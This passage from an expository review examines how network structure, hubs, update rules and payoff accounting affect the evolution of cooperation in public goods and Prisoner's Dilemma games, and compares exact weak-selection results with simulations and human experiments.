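Under best-partner copying, the hubs' initial strategies decided the outcome of many runs within a few generations. Over a range of r, about half of the runs ended with everybody cooperating and the other half with everybody defecting.

The disagreement with Peña and Rochat arises partly because the two studies used different baselines. Peña and Rochat compared populations with hubs to one in which everyone belongs to exactly five groups, whereas in the comparison population of Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, the number of groups per player already varied moderately. Moving from equality to moderate inequality may help cooperators more than increasing inequality further. The copying rule may also contribute. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues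 let players copy all their partners with equal probability, the rule under which Peña and Rochat found the least cooperation on Barabási–Albert networks.

Peña and Rochat also tested whether cooperation changes when the same players meet in several groups. They kept five groups per player and five players per group and compared a ring, a square lattice, a random regular network and a random assignment to groups, each with 1,024 players who could copy any of their partners. A player had eight different partners on the ring, 12 on the lattice, about 16 on the random regular network and about 20 under random assignment. At every r, more overlap between groups led to as much cooperation or more. Overlap helps cooperators find each other and gives them fewer defecting partners.

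Perc and colleagues use this finding to explain the high cooperation on scale-free networks, where groups built the usual way also overlap a lot. Simulations by Peña and Rochat do not support this explanation. They kept the group sizes and the number of groups per player from a Barabási–Albert network but assigned players to groups at random, and cooperation was almost the same as with the original overlapping groups. Overlap helped on the regular structures, including the square lattice, but made little difference where a few players belonged to very many groups.

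## Exact conditions when payoffs matter little

A simulation gives the critical r for one network, one update rule and one noise level. Formulas that cover whole families of networks exist mainly for weak selection, the limit in which earnings barely affect whom a player copies. In simulations with strong selection, cooperators do better on networks with hubs than on a grid, but under the weak-selection formulas a network with very large hubs can be worse for them than a grid.

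### Copying almost at random

In the earlier example, a cooperator who earns 2.3 compares itself with a defector who earns 2.5. At a selection strength of β = 0.01, it switches with probability 0.5005. For such small β, the Fermi rule is nearly linear and approximately equals ½ + β × (difference in earnings)/4. Mathematicians can therefore calculate how strategies spread by pure chance, then check whether earnings raise a lone cooperator's chance of taking over above 1/N or lower it below 1/N.

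Even when payoffs have no effect, the chance that a single player's strategy takes over the network depends on where that player is. Wang and Su derive a weight for each position, and these weights imply that under pairwise comparison and death-birth updating, the chance is proportional to the player's number of links. On a star with nine leaves, a strategy that starts at the hub takes over with probability 1/2, and one that starts at a given leaf does so with probability 1/18. Under birth-death updating, where a player chosen according to fitness passes its strategy to a random neighbour, the chance is inversely proportional to the number of links, and a strategy that starts at the hub takes over with probability 1/82. The 1/N benchmark averages over all starting positions, so these differences cancel out.

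Payoffs have a very small effect by construction. To measure it, Wang and Su ran between a million and a billion simulations per setting, with β between 0.01 and 0.025.

### The rule b/c > k

In 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues found a simple rule for the donation game, with benefit b and cost c. If everyone has k neighbours and the population is very large, death-birth updating favours cooperation when b/c is greater than k. Wang and colleagues outline the derivation, which uses pair approximation to track the share x of cooperators and the probability q that a random neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates.

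At weak selection, q changes much faster than x, because every act of copying alters the local arrangement while x drifts only in proportion to β. So q settles at x + (1 − x)/(k − 1) long before x has changed noticeably. With four neighbours and 10 per cent cooperators, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 0.4 and a defector's neighbour with probability 0.07. The difference is 1/(k − 1), here one third, whatever the share of cooperators.

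Suppose a player dies, and a cooperator and a defector among its neighbours compete for the empty site. Both received the same payoff from the dead player. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, and among these the cooperator has on average (k − 1) × 1/(k − 1) = 1 more cooperator than the defector. The cooperator therefore gains an extra b, but it loses c for each of its k neighbours. Its expected payoff is higher than the defector's if b > kc.

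Under pairwise comparison, the two competitors are neighbours. The cooperator still has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Their expected benefits are equal and only the cooperator bears the cost, so selection never favours cooperation, however large b is.

The rule also covers common pots if players earn only from the pot they host. Splitting such a pot into donation games as before turns the condition b/c > k into r > G/2, which is r > 2.5 on the four-neighbour lattice.

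Pair approximation assumes an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for everyone and no triangles. The exact condition for N players with k neighbours each, on a network where every position looks alike, is b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). With k = 4, this threshold is 4.26 for 100 players, and in a population of eight no ratio is high enough. Triangles do not appear in the formula, so they do not affect the two-player game at weak selection. They do matter for overlapping pots, as the exact results below show. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) extended the approximation to group games. The approximation agreed with simulations on random regular networks and on rings where each player has two neighbours, but differed systematically from them on networks with many loops, such as lattices.

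### Tracing strategies to a common source

Benjamin Allen and colleagues removed all three assumptions in 2017 with a method that works on any network. Every player copied their strategy from a neighbour, who had copied it from another neighbour, and so on. Tracing this chain of sources back in time gives a random walk along the links. The method compares two players by tracing both chains together, moving one of them, chosen at random, in each step. When the chains reach the same player, the two strategies have a common source and must be the same.

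The expected number of steps until the chains meet is called the coalescence time, τ. Players with a short coalescence time usually share a strategy, and those with a long one often differ. The times satisfy one linear equation per pair of players:

τ(i, j) = 1 + ½ × (average of τ(l, j) over i's neighbours l) + ½ × (average of τ(i, l) over j's neighbours l)

A star with nine leaves needs only two such equations, because there are only two kinds of pair. If the chains are at two different leaves, the first step takes one of them to the hub, so τ(leaf, leaf) = 1 + τ(hub, leaf). If one chain is at the hub and the other at a leaf, then half the time the chain at the leaf moves to the hub and the two meet. Otherwise the chain at the hub moves to a random leaf, which differs from the other chain's leaf with probability 8/9. So τ(hub, leaf) = 1 + ½ × 8/9 × τ(leaf, leaf). The solution is τ(hub, leaf)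 = 2.6 and τ(leaf, leaf) = 3.6.

For the donation game under death-birth updating, the critical b/c is τ₂/(τ₃ − τ₁), where τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ are the average coalescence times for two players at the ends of a random walk of one, two or three steps. On a star, a walk of one or three steps always joins the hub and a leaf, so τ₃ equals τ₁ and no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation. When the hub dies, its leaves compete to replace it. They have all received the same from the hub, so a cooperating leaf always earns c less than a defecting one. Linking the hubs of two large stars lowers the critical b/c to 2.5.

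Under pairwise comparison, the critical ratio is τ₁/(τ₂ − τ₁). The denominator is negative on every network, not only regular ones, so this rule never favours cooperation in the donation game.

### The condition for common pots

Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, the published version of their 2024 preprint, apply this method to overlapping pots, with a fixed cost per game and averaged payoffs. The calculation has three steps:

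1. Solve the equations above for the coalescence time of every pair of players.
2. For every pair i and j, take each pot that i belongs to and average τ(j, m) − τ(i, m) over its members m. Then average the results over i's pots and call this number Υ(i, j). It is large when i's pots are full of players more closely related to i than to j, who therefore tend to share i's strategy.
3. Add up τ(i, j) over all pairs that compete, do the same for Υ(i, j), and divide the first sum by the second. The result is the critical r.

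The two players in a competing pair are neighbours under pairwise comparison and two steps apart under death-birth updating. The sums weight each pair by how often a random walk connects its players.

On the four-neighbour lattice, the result fits the weights used earlier, by which a cooperator earns more than a defector when r exceeds 25 divided by the difference in their totals. At weak selection, the average difference decides the outcome:

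| Part of the average difference | Pairwise comparison | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|
| The cooperator's own contribution | 5 | 5 |
| Neighbours' contributions | 0 | 2 |
| More distant partners' contributions | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |
| Critical r | 25/5 = 5 | 25/7 ≈ 3.57 |

The middle rows follow from the argument about the donation game. A cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector it competes with under death-birth updating, but no more under pairwise comparison.

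Under pairwise comparison, a very large lattice does not help cooperators. The critical r equals the group size, as it does in a population without structure, and Wang and Su show that this holds for any regular network. In a finite population the critical r is higher, at (N − 1)G/(N − G), which is 5.21 for 100 players and 6 for a 5 × 5 grid. Cooperators succeed only when contributing already raises the contributor's own payoff. This agrees with the simulations at very strong noise, where the boundary also lies at r = 5. The support that cooperators get at r = 3.74 therefore depends on players giving earnings substantial weight.

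Under death-birth updating, the critical r for a large regular network is G²/(G + w), where w is the average number of pots that a player shares with a neighbour. Triangles increase this number:

| Network | G | w | Critical r, pairwise comparison | Critical r, death-birth | Death-birth value as r/G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice, four neighbours | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.57 | 0.71 |
| Kagome lattice | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3.13 | 0.63 |
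| Ring, four neighbours | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 2.94 | 0.59 |
| Square lattice, eight neighbours | 9 | 5 | 9 | 81/14 ≈ 5.79 | 0.64 |

At weak selection, overlapping pots do not help cooperation as they do in simulations. The death-birth threshold on the square lattice is 2.5 with one pot per player and 3.57 with five. With five pots, nearly half of a player's income depends on partners beyond its neighbours, and a cooperator has no more cooperators among these partners than its competitor has. Under strong selection, cooperators can form clusters large enough to include these distant partners.

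### Stars and linked stars

For a star, the critical r under death-birth updating is 4 for any number of leaves, and Wang and Su give a direct argument for it. When a leaf dies, the hub always fills its place because it is the leaf's only neighbour, so payoffs have no effect. When the hub dies, its leaves compete to replace it. Each leaf belongs to two pots, its own with the hub and the hub's with all the leaves. Every leaf receives the same share of the hub's pot and the same benefit from the hub's contribution to the leaf's own pot. The leaves differ only in that a cooperating leaf contributes 2 in total and gets back r/2 from its own pot, so it earns more than a defecting leaf if r is above 4.

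The coalescence times give the same ratio. In a leaf's own pot, the average of τ(j, m) − τ(i, m) is half of τ(leaf, leaf), and in the hub's pot the differences cancel. Averaging over the two pots gives Υ = τ(leaf, leaf)/4, so the ratio is 4. Pairwise comparison and birth-death updating also give 4 for very large stars, but with nine leaves pairwise comparison gives 4.64.

Wang and Su describe stars as especially good for cooperation, since the critical r stays at 4 while on regular networks it rises with group size. But the average group on a large star has only three members, and selection starts to favour cooperation only when nobody on the star faces a dilemma. At r = 4 and with nine leaves, for example, a cooperating leaf gets back 2.4 units for the 2 it contributes, and the hub also gains from contributing.

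Stars with linked hubs are a different matter. These are the critical values for stars with very many leaves:

| Network | Pairwise comparison, averaged payoffs | Death-birth, averaged payoffs | Pairwise comparison, accumulated payoffs | Death-birth, accumulated payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Two stars with linked hubs | 2.67 | 1.82 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Many stars, all hubs linked | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1 |

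The smallest pots have two members, so when r is below 2, contributing lowers a player's own earnings in every pot. Several of these values of r are below 2, and at those values the network favours cooperation against the players' own interest. Under death-birth updating with accumulated payoffs, linked stars favour cooperation for any r above 1, which is whenever cooperation benefits the group.

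The coalescence times explain why the link helps. With n leaves per hub, a leaf's chain meets its own hub's chain after about 5 steps but needs about 2n steps to meet the chain of a player on the other star. Players on the same star therefore nearly always use the same strategy, while the two stars often use different ones. Cooperation then spreads mainly through competition between a cooperating star, whose members earn r − 1 per pot, and a defecting star, whose members earn nothing. It spread the same way between the two linked stars in the strong-selection example. The critical value of 1 applies only to very large stars. The exact formula gives 1.54 with nine leaves per hub and 1.07 with a hundred. The benefit also depends on the update rule. Under birth-death updating with averaged payoffs, the critical r stays at 4 however many stars are linked.

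Under pairwise comparison, accumulated payoffs lower the threshold of a single star from 4 to 1.5. A hub with very many leaves then earns so much more or less than any leaf that the leaf's earnings hardly count. The hub's income comes almost entirely from the pots its leaves host, so the condition depends on how the hub's strategy affects its earnings there. For large stars, τ(hub, leaf) is 3 and τ(leaf, leaf) is 4. A cooperating hub's own cost has weight 3. The benefit has weight 3 from the hub's own contribution and 4 − 3 = 1 from its leaves, which resemble the hub more than they resemble each other. Each unit of benefit returns r/2, so the condition is 4 × r/2 > 3, or r > 1.5.

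### Networks with triangles and hubs

Wang and Su then calculated the critical r for 260,000 random networks of 100 players, with averaged payoffs. On Erdős–Rényi networks, the critical r rose with the number of links. On small-world networks, it rose as rewiring destroyed triangles, but the rise was large only under death-birth updating. The update rule also matters on what they call a ceiling fan, a star whose leaves are linked in pairs so that each pair forms a triangle with the hub. For a very large fan, the critical r is 3.38 under death-birth updating, lower than the star's 4, but 5.25 under pairwise comparison.

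For scale-free networks, Wang and Su varied how strongly new players prefer to link to players who already have many links. The chance of choosing a player is proportional to its number of links raised to the power γ, and γ = 1 is the standard Barabási–Albert model. As γ rose, the critical r first fell slightly and then increased, so moderate inequality in the number of links was best for cooperation. They attribute this to several factors acting together, since γ changes the number of triangles as well as how many links each player has.

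An extreme case shows why too much inequality hurts cooperation. Suppose two linked hubs are each connected to all the other players, called leaves, which have no other links. The average number of links is about 4, as on the square lattice. For a very large population, the three steps above give a critical r of 7.9 under pairwise comparison and 13.5 under death-birth updating, compared with 5 and 3.57 on the lattice. Under death-birth updating, a cooperating leaf contributes 3 units and gets back r/3 from its own pot. All leaves earn the same from the hubs' pots, so a cooperating leaf needs r above 9 to earn more than a defecting one. The two hubs also compete to replace each leaf that dies. They belong to all the same pots, so a cooperating hub always earns less than a defecting one, which raises the threshold further.

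Wang and Su confirmed the calculations with simulations on three sample networks with an average of about four links per player. Cooperation did best on the small-world network, second best on the Erdős–Rényi network and worst on the scale-free network. The scale-free sample had γ = 2, which makes a player with 20 links a hundred times as likely to gain a new one as a player with two, compared with ten times in the standard model. The result therefore applies more to networks with very large hubs than to the usual Barabási–Albert network. Rewiring half of the links had removed most of the small-world sample's triangles, so its lead probably owes more to its fairly equal degrees than to the triangles.

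### Almost every network, but at a high r

Wang and Su calculated the critical r for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players. Under pairwise comparison, 98.6 per cent had a critical r between 0 and 30, and the other update rules gave similar shares. The only network that never favours cooperation is the one where every player is linked to every other, because all players then share the same pots and a defector always earns more than a cooperator. In the donation game, by contrast, no network favours cooperation under pairwise comparison or birth-death updating, and about half do not under death-birth updating.

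Wang and Su conclude that group games have a fundamental advantage because a cooperator gets back a share of its own contribution. But in a network of eight players no pot has more than eight members, so a player gains by contributing to any pot once r is above 8. A limit of 30 on r therefore includes many networks on which cooperation wins only at values of r far above the point where the dilemma disappears. Wang and Su acknowledge that the difference from the donation game comes partly from how cases are counted. When r exceeds G, the equivalent donation game has a negative cost, which the usual analysis excludes.

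The same caution applies to their four real networks: alliances among 16 tribes in New Guinea, preferred working partners among 29 schoolchildren, feeding relations in the Everglades and contacts among 17 barn swallows. The tribes had 7.25 links on average, and the critical r ranged from 13.3 to 17.0, depending on the update rule and the way of counting payoffs. The average group had 8.25 members, so at these values contributors got back more than one unit, on average, for each unit they put in. The same was true of the other three networks. The preprint suggested that group games could be a universal way for cooperation to arise. The published version calls them promising and adds that the real networks need a higher r than regular networks with the same average number of links.

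### Why the simulations favour hubs

In the simulations of Santos and colleagues, cooperators survived on scale-free networks from r = 1.5, well below the threshold on a grid. Their model and Wang and Su's differ in several ways at once:

| | Simulations from 2008 | Wang and Su's scale-free networks |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of earnings on copying | Strong | Barely any |
| Payoffs | Accumulated | Averaged |
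| Cost of cooperating | Fixed per person (largest effect) or per game | Fixed per game |
| Number of players | 1,000 | 100 |
| Starting population | Half cooperators | One cooperator |

Averaged payoffs are the best-tested explanation. Szolnoki and colleagues and *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules* found that, under strong selection, averaging removes the advantage of hubs in two-player games. Wang and Su's formulas show that averaging also matters under weak selection. Switching from averaged to accumulated payoffs lowers the threshold of a large star under pairwise comparison from 4 to 1.5, and that of the network with two dominant hubs from 7.9 to 3, below the lattice's 5. So the way payoffs are counted can by itself reverse whether a hub network or a lattice has the lower threshold.

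Accumulated payoffs do not lower the threshold for cooperation under every update rule. With death-birth updating, they make the threshold of the two-hub network grow without limit as the population grows, because a cooperating hub contributes to thousands of pots that it shares with its defecting rival. On the real networks, accumulated payoffs lowered the critical r in ten of twelve comparisons, with reductions ranging from less than 1 per cent to about 22 per cent. Both exceptions involved death-birth updating.

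The cost of cooperating also matters. *Effect of the fixed cost per individual on the fixation probability* tests the weak-selection prediction that, with a fixed cost per cooperator, selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds the harmonic mean of the players' numbers of links. On a regular network this reduces to b/c > k. On an unequal network the harmonic mean is below the ordinary average. If half the players have two links and half have six, the average is 4 but the harmonic mean is 3. Simulations on small-world, random and scale-free networks roughly agreed with the prediction. Under this cost rule, unequal numbers of links help cooperators even when payoffs barely matter, which fits the much larger effect of hubs that Santos and colleagues found with a fixed cost per cooperator.

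The effect of selection strength has been tested less. Wang and Su report that their results can remain qualitatively the same as selection becomes stronger. The simulations of hubs all used strong selection, under which a cooperating hub can keep cooperating while its neighbours copy it. Under weak selection, a hub is almost as likely to copy a defecting leaf as the leaf is to copy the hub. On the square lattice, simulations at many noise levels cover the range between strong and weak selection, and the critical r rises towards 5 as noise grows.

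Population size is the least tested explanation. All of Wang and Su's scale-free networks had 100 players, about the size at which Santos and colleagues found that chance made their results less clear. On the square lattice, size hardly affects the death-birth threshold, which is 3.77 with 100 players and 3.57 with infinitely many. Size matters more for linked stars, so larger scale-free networks might also support cooperation better than those with 100 players.

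Hubs do not always hinder cooperation under weak selection. In *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019) study several types of shared benefit on arbitrary networks and find that unequal numbers of partners can enhance prosocial behaviour. Wang and Su add that evolution in that model can promote such behaviour even when it is not best for the group. This also happened in the simulations where hubs spread cooperation at r = 0.6.

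### What the method can and cannot reach

The exact method is easiest to extend to new networks, because the formula is already known and only the coalescence times need calculating. Wang and colleagues rank changes to the payoffs as harder and changes to the copying process as the hardest. Linear pots require only the coalescence times of pairs, but pots with a minimum number of contributors or increasing returns may require the times at which three or more chains meet. A new copying process requires deriving the condition from the beginning, which researchers have done for networks that change over time and for players who update at different rates.

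Computing power also limits the population size. The number of pairs grows with the square of the population, so a thousand players involve about half a million coalescence times. Wang and colleagues report that a personal laptop lacks the memory for a population of this size, and that the largest population in the literature has about 5,000 players. The same laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000 players.

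The most serious restriction is that the theory requires weak selection. At general selection strengths, the computation needed for an exact result grows exponentially with the population, and it is feasible only on special networks such as stars. Coalescence times also describe the average relation between a few players and do not capture the large clusters of cooperators that grow, collide and break up on a grid. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using the theory alongside simulations.

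## People and other players who do not copy richer neighbours

In most of the models discussed so far, players compare earnings with a neighbour and tend to copy the strategy of whoever earned more. Cooperation spreads from a block of cooperators on a lattice, or from a cooperating hub, only because other players react to the high earnings there. Several research teams have tested whether people behave this way by paying them to play on networks.

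### The same outcome on a lattice and on a heterogeneous network

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest comparison, with 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón. Of these, 625 played on a 25 × 25 four-neighbour lattice with joined edges, and 604 played on a heterogeneous network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Every round, each student chose one action and played it against all neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7 units, a defector got 10 from a cooperator, and anyone who met a defector got nothing. This is the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with a temptation of 10/7, or about 1.43.

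The students kept the same neighbours for 51 rounds. They then played a 59-round control in which the computer gave them new neighbours every round but kept each student's number of neighbours the same. They did not know how long either part would last.

Simulated players would have cooperated much more on the scale-free network than on the lattice. At this temptation, cooperators dominate scale-free networks if players add up their earnings. On the four-neighbour lattice, cooperators die out under the Fermi rule and remain a minority under best-neighbour copying.

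Students cooperated at almost the same rate on both networks. About 60 per cent cooperated at first, and the share fell quickly to about 40 per cent and then slowly to about 30 per cent. The spread of individual behaviour, from people who almost never cooperated to people who almost always did, was also statistically indistinguishable between the networks. In the control, cooperation was low from the first round. On the heterogeneous network, students with many neighbours did not cooperate significantly more or less than others, although the network had too few hubs to measure this well.

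The experiment is a weaker test of the effect of hubs than its size suggests. The screen showed each neighbour's earnings per link, not the total. Suppose a cooperating hub has 16 neighbours, half of them cooperators, and a defector has two neighbours, both cooperators. The hub earns 56 units in total and the defector 20, but the students saw 3.5 for the hub and 10 for the defector. In simulations, this kind of averaging removes the hubs' advantage even when players copy richer neighbours. Only one group of students played on each network, so the comparison has only two independent observations.

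### What people respond to

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, tried to measure the copying rule directly. They divided 400 biology students into groups of 16 on a 4 × 4 lattice, where everyone had four neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid €0.30, defecting against a cooperator €0.40, mutual defection €0.10, and cooperating against a defector nothing. Players in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds, and players in the other ten got new neighbours every round. Cooperation started at 70.0 per cent with fixed neighbours and 70.6 per cent with changing ones, then declined in both, with no significant difference between them.

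At the start, 62 per cent of decisions matched what the best-earning player in the neighbourhood had done. The share that did not match shrank by about 4 per cent per round. Many of the non-matching decisions were spontaneous switches. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated defected 28 per cent of the time (an estimate from only 45 cases), and defectors whose neighbours all defected cooperated 25 per cent of the time.

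Switching this often breaks up clusters. If five players deep inside a block of cooperators each defect with a probability of 28 per cent, the chance that all five still cooperate one round later is only 19 per cent. Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who copied the best neighbour but often chose at random. The simulation reproduced the decline, and keeping neighbours fixed made almost no difference. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on these results, limits the conclusion to the time spans that experiments can cover.

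A match of 62 per cent is also weak evidence of copying, because with only two actions many decisions match by accident. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) checked for this in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, with 169 people on a 13 × 13 lattice, eight neighbours each and the same payoffs as the later Aragón experiment, in euro cents. Cooperation began above 50 per cent, settled at around 20 per cent after some 25 rounds and stayed there in a control with changing neighbours. In a second run with fixed neighbours, it fell from 32 per cent to roughly the same level. By contrast, simulated players who copied the best neighbour on a lattice of this size always ended up with either no cooperation or nearly full cooperation.

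More than 70 per cent of the decisions in this experiment matched best-neighbour copying. Grujić and colleagues then used a computer to shuffle the participants' positions at random a thousand times, keeping each person's sequence of actions. The decisions matched about as well after shuffling, when the neighbours were people the participant had never seen. In questionnaires afterwards, nobody reported having copied the best neighbour.

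Two other things did predict what people would do: how many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round, and whether they had cooperated themselves. Grujić and colleagues call the pattern moody conditional cooperation. With the values that researchers later took from this experiment for a model, the probability of cooperating is:

| Share of neighbours who cooperated | 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
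|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After cooperating oneself | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| After defecting oneself | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

People who had just cooperated were much more likely to cooperate again when many of their neighbours did. People who had just defected were, if anything, slightly less likely to cooperate when many neighbours did, which looks more like exploitation than reciprocity. In the first run, Grujić and colleagues classified 125 of the 169 participants as conditional cooperators, who followed this pattern, 41 as people who always or mostly defected, and only three as people who always or mostly cooperated.

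The Aragón students followed the same rule on both networks, and the earnings gaps they saw did not predict their next action. *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* finds support for moody conditional cooperation in all three lattice experiments it covers, and no significant evidence for best-neighbour copying or pairwise comparison.

People sometimes respond to their neighbours' earnings, however. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 participants play on 4 × 4 lattices for 50 rounds. Five groups of 16 saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, and four groups saw only the actions. In both treatments, cooperation fell from about 50 to about 30 per cent within ten rounds. According to their regression, participants changed action about 29 per cent of the time when their neighbour earned no more than they did. When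 the neighbour earned ten points more, this rose to 35 per cent if earnings were hidden and 44 per cent if they were visible. The richer neighbours were mostly defectors, so this copying helped defection more than cooperation.

### Why the network drops out

Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, built the moody rule into a simulation. They mixed 10,000 players of three types: conditional cooperators, players who cooperate 80 per cent of the time, and players who cooperate 20 per cent of the time. They ran the mixture on a square lattice, an Erdős–Rényi network and a Barabási–Albert network, and with everybody meeting everybody. The average level of cooperation depended on the proportions of the three types and not on the network, a prediction that the Aragón experiment tested.

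The simplest case has only conditional cooperators. Suppose a share x of the population cooperated in the last round, and everyone saw about this share among their neighbours. The share in the next round is then

x(0.38 + 0.62x) + (1 − x)(0.15 − 0.10x) = 0.15 + 0.13x + 0.72x².

Cooperation starts at 60 per cent, falls to 49, 38, 31 and 26 per cent in the following rounds, and settles at 21 per cent. The formula does not include the payoffs or the number of neighbours.

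Players on a real network see different shares of cooperation, but this has little effect on the overall level. If half of a group of players who have just cooperated see 20 per cent cooperation and the other half see 60 per cent, they cooperate again with probabilities of 0.504 and 0.752, or 0.628 on average. The probability is also 0.628 if all of them see 40 per cent. Because the probability rises linearly with the share a player sees, uneven surroundings change who cooperates but not how many do. Clusters could still raise the total if cooperators saw much more cooperation than defectors did, but the simulations closely match the formula for a well-mixed population, which shows that this effect is small.

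A hub has no special influence under this rule either. A cooperating hub may earn more than anyone else, but each of its neighbours counts it as one cooperator among several.

The network did affect how earnings were distributed and, slightly, how quickly cooperation settled. The conclusion also applies only to people. In biological models earnings stand for offspring, so payoffs matter whether or not players consider them. The model also does not produce the slow decline in the Aragón data, which the experimenters attribute to conditional cooperators who gave up and became defectors. Its rule for how people respond to neighbours comes from one experiment with one set of payoffs, so it cannot predict what people do when cooperation brings larger benefits.

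### Larger benefits on fixed networks

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues arranged people in a ring and linked each person to the nearest one, two or three players on each side. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60 points, depending on the treatment. According to the weak-selection rule for very large populations, cooperation should succeed when the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is larger than the number of neighbours k.

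In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale University played 50 rounds with two neighbours and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when positions changed every round. In the second, 1,163 online participants played 15 rounds in groups of about 24, and the experiment covered all nine combinations of k and b/c. Cooperation stabilised where b/c was above k and kept falling elsewhere. In the stable groups, cooperators formed clusters, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Cooperation declined when positions were shuffled, as in the first experiment, so the high benefit alone does not explain the stable cooperation.

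People in the favourable settings also experimented less. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 5 per cent of the time when b/c was above k and 14 per cent of the time otherwise. Rand and colleagues suggest that the frequent switching in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment may have been a reasonable response to a game in which cooperation had poor prospects.

They also point out that most earlier experiments had not met the condition that b/c exceed the number of neighbours. The experiment by Traulsen and colleagues had b/c = 3 with four neighbours. For games that do not reduce to a single benefit and cost, the corresponding ratio is (R + T − P − S)/(T + P − R − S). With R = 7, T = 10 and P = S = 0, it is 17/3, or about 5.67. This was too low for the eight neighbours in the experiment by Grujić and colleagues but high enough for the four neighbours on the Aragón lattice. By this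 standard, the 2012 experiment could have found an effect, but it did not. Rand and colleagues reply that it had only one group per network and that its high-school students may experiment more than the older participants in their own study.

Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs (R = 5, S = 0, T = 6, P = 1) that met the condition, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 and four neighbours. They expected 45 to 60 per cent cooperation. When it fell to between 30 and 40 per cent and defectors clearly earned more than cooperators, they concluded that the condition may need revision.

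But b/c > k holds for very large populations, and their groups had 16 players. For a population that small, the exact condition requires a ratio above 7. Here are the thresholds for the experiments on lattices and rings:

| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours | Ratio | Ratio needed at this size | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Declined |
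| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | Fell to about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.04 | Fell to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, Yale | about 8 | 2 | 6 | 2.9 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Stable |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Fell to 30–40% |

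With the correction for size, the 2020 experiment no longer contradicts the condition, and the Aragón lattice is the only exception left in the table. It is hard to dismiss because it has by far the largest population and its ratio was well above the threshold. Its payoffs could have shown an effect under the death-birth rule, on which the condition is based, but not under the Fermi rule.

Rand's participants may have followed the condition without copying anyone. When b/c is above k, a single cooperating neighbour covers the cost of cooperating, so people may keep cooperating as long as they do not lose by it. This explanation does not fit the other experiments well. In the Aragón game, a cooperator could never earn less than zero, the payoff from mutual defection, and earned 7 with one cooperating neighbour, yet cooperation collapsed.

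Direct reciprocity is another possible explanation, since fixed neighbours can reward and punish each other over many rounds. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) argues that local interaction makes this possible. A third possible explanation is that players learn from their own results. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* simulated 100 players with two neighbours each, who adjusted their behaviour according to how satisfying their own earnings were. With b/c = 6, they cooperated more on a fixed network than on a shuffled one. With b/c = 2, the difference disappeared, as it did among people.

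None of this tells us whether hubs would help. Rand and colleagues used only rings, and they leave other networks to future work.

### Experiments with shared pots

The experiment closest to the N-person game is in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011). It placed 24 online participants on one of five networks. Everyone always had five neighbours, but the clustering coefficient ranged from 1 for four separate groups of six to 0.09 for a random regular network. Participants received 10 points in each of ten rounds and decided how many to contribute. They earned only from the pot they shared with their own neighbours.

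In 23 runs, average contributions declined in much the same way on all five networks, with no significant difference in any round. Suri and Watts also re-examined a 2007 experiment by Alessandra Cassar, which had seemed to show that small-world networks reduce cooperation. They found that cooperation already differed between the networks in the first rounds, before the structure could have had any effect, and that the gap hardly changed afterwards.

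They then replaced four of the 24 players with automated ones that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. People contributed more next to the full contributors and less next to the non-contributors, so they were conditional cooperators. Clustering did not make either effect consistently stronger. Two linked people with the same automated neighbour contributed more similar amounts, but they were as likely to become less generous together as more generous, so the changes cancelled out on average.

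Cooperation did not spread far, either. When the automated players sat together in pairs, people next to two of them contributed more than people next to none but less than people next to one. Suri and Watts take this as a sign that too much generosity invites free riding. People two steps away from the automated players contributed slightly less than people did in runs without them.

This is good evidence against an effect of triangles at these payoffs, but not evidence about hubs, because everyone had the same number of neighbours. The weak-selection condition would not have predicted an effect, because Rand and colleagues calculate an effective benefit-to-cost ratio of 2.67 for this game, well below the five neighbours each participant had. No model of copying would have predicted one either, because participants could not see how much their neighbours had earned.

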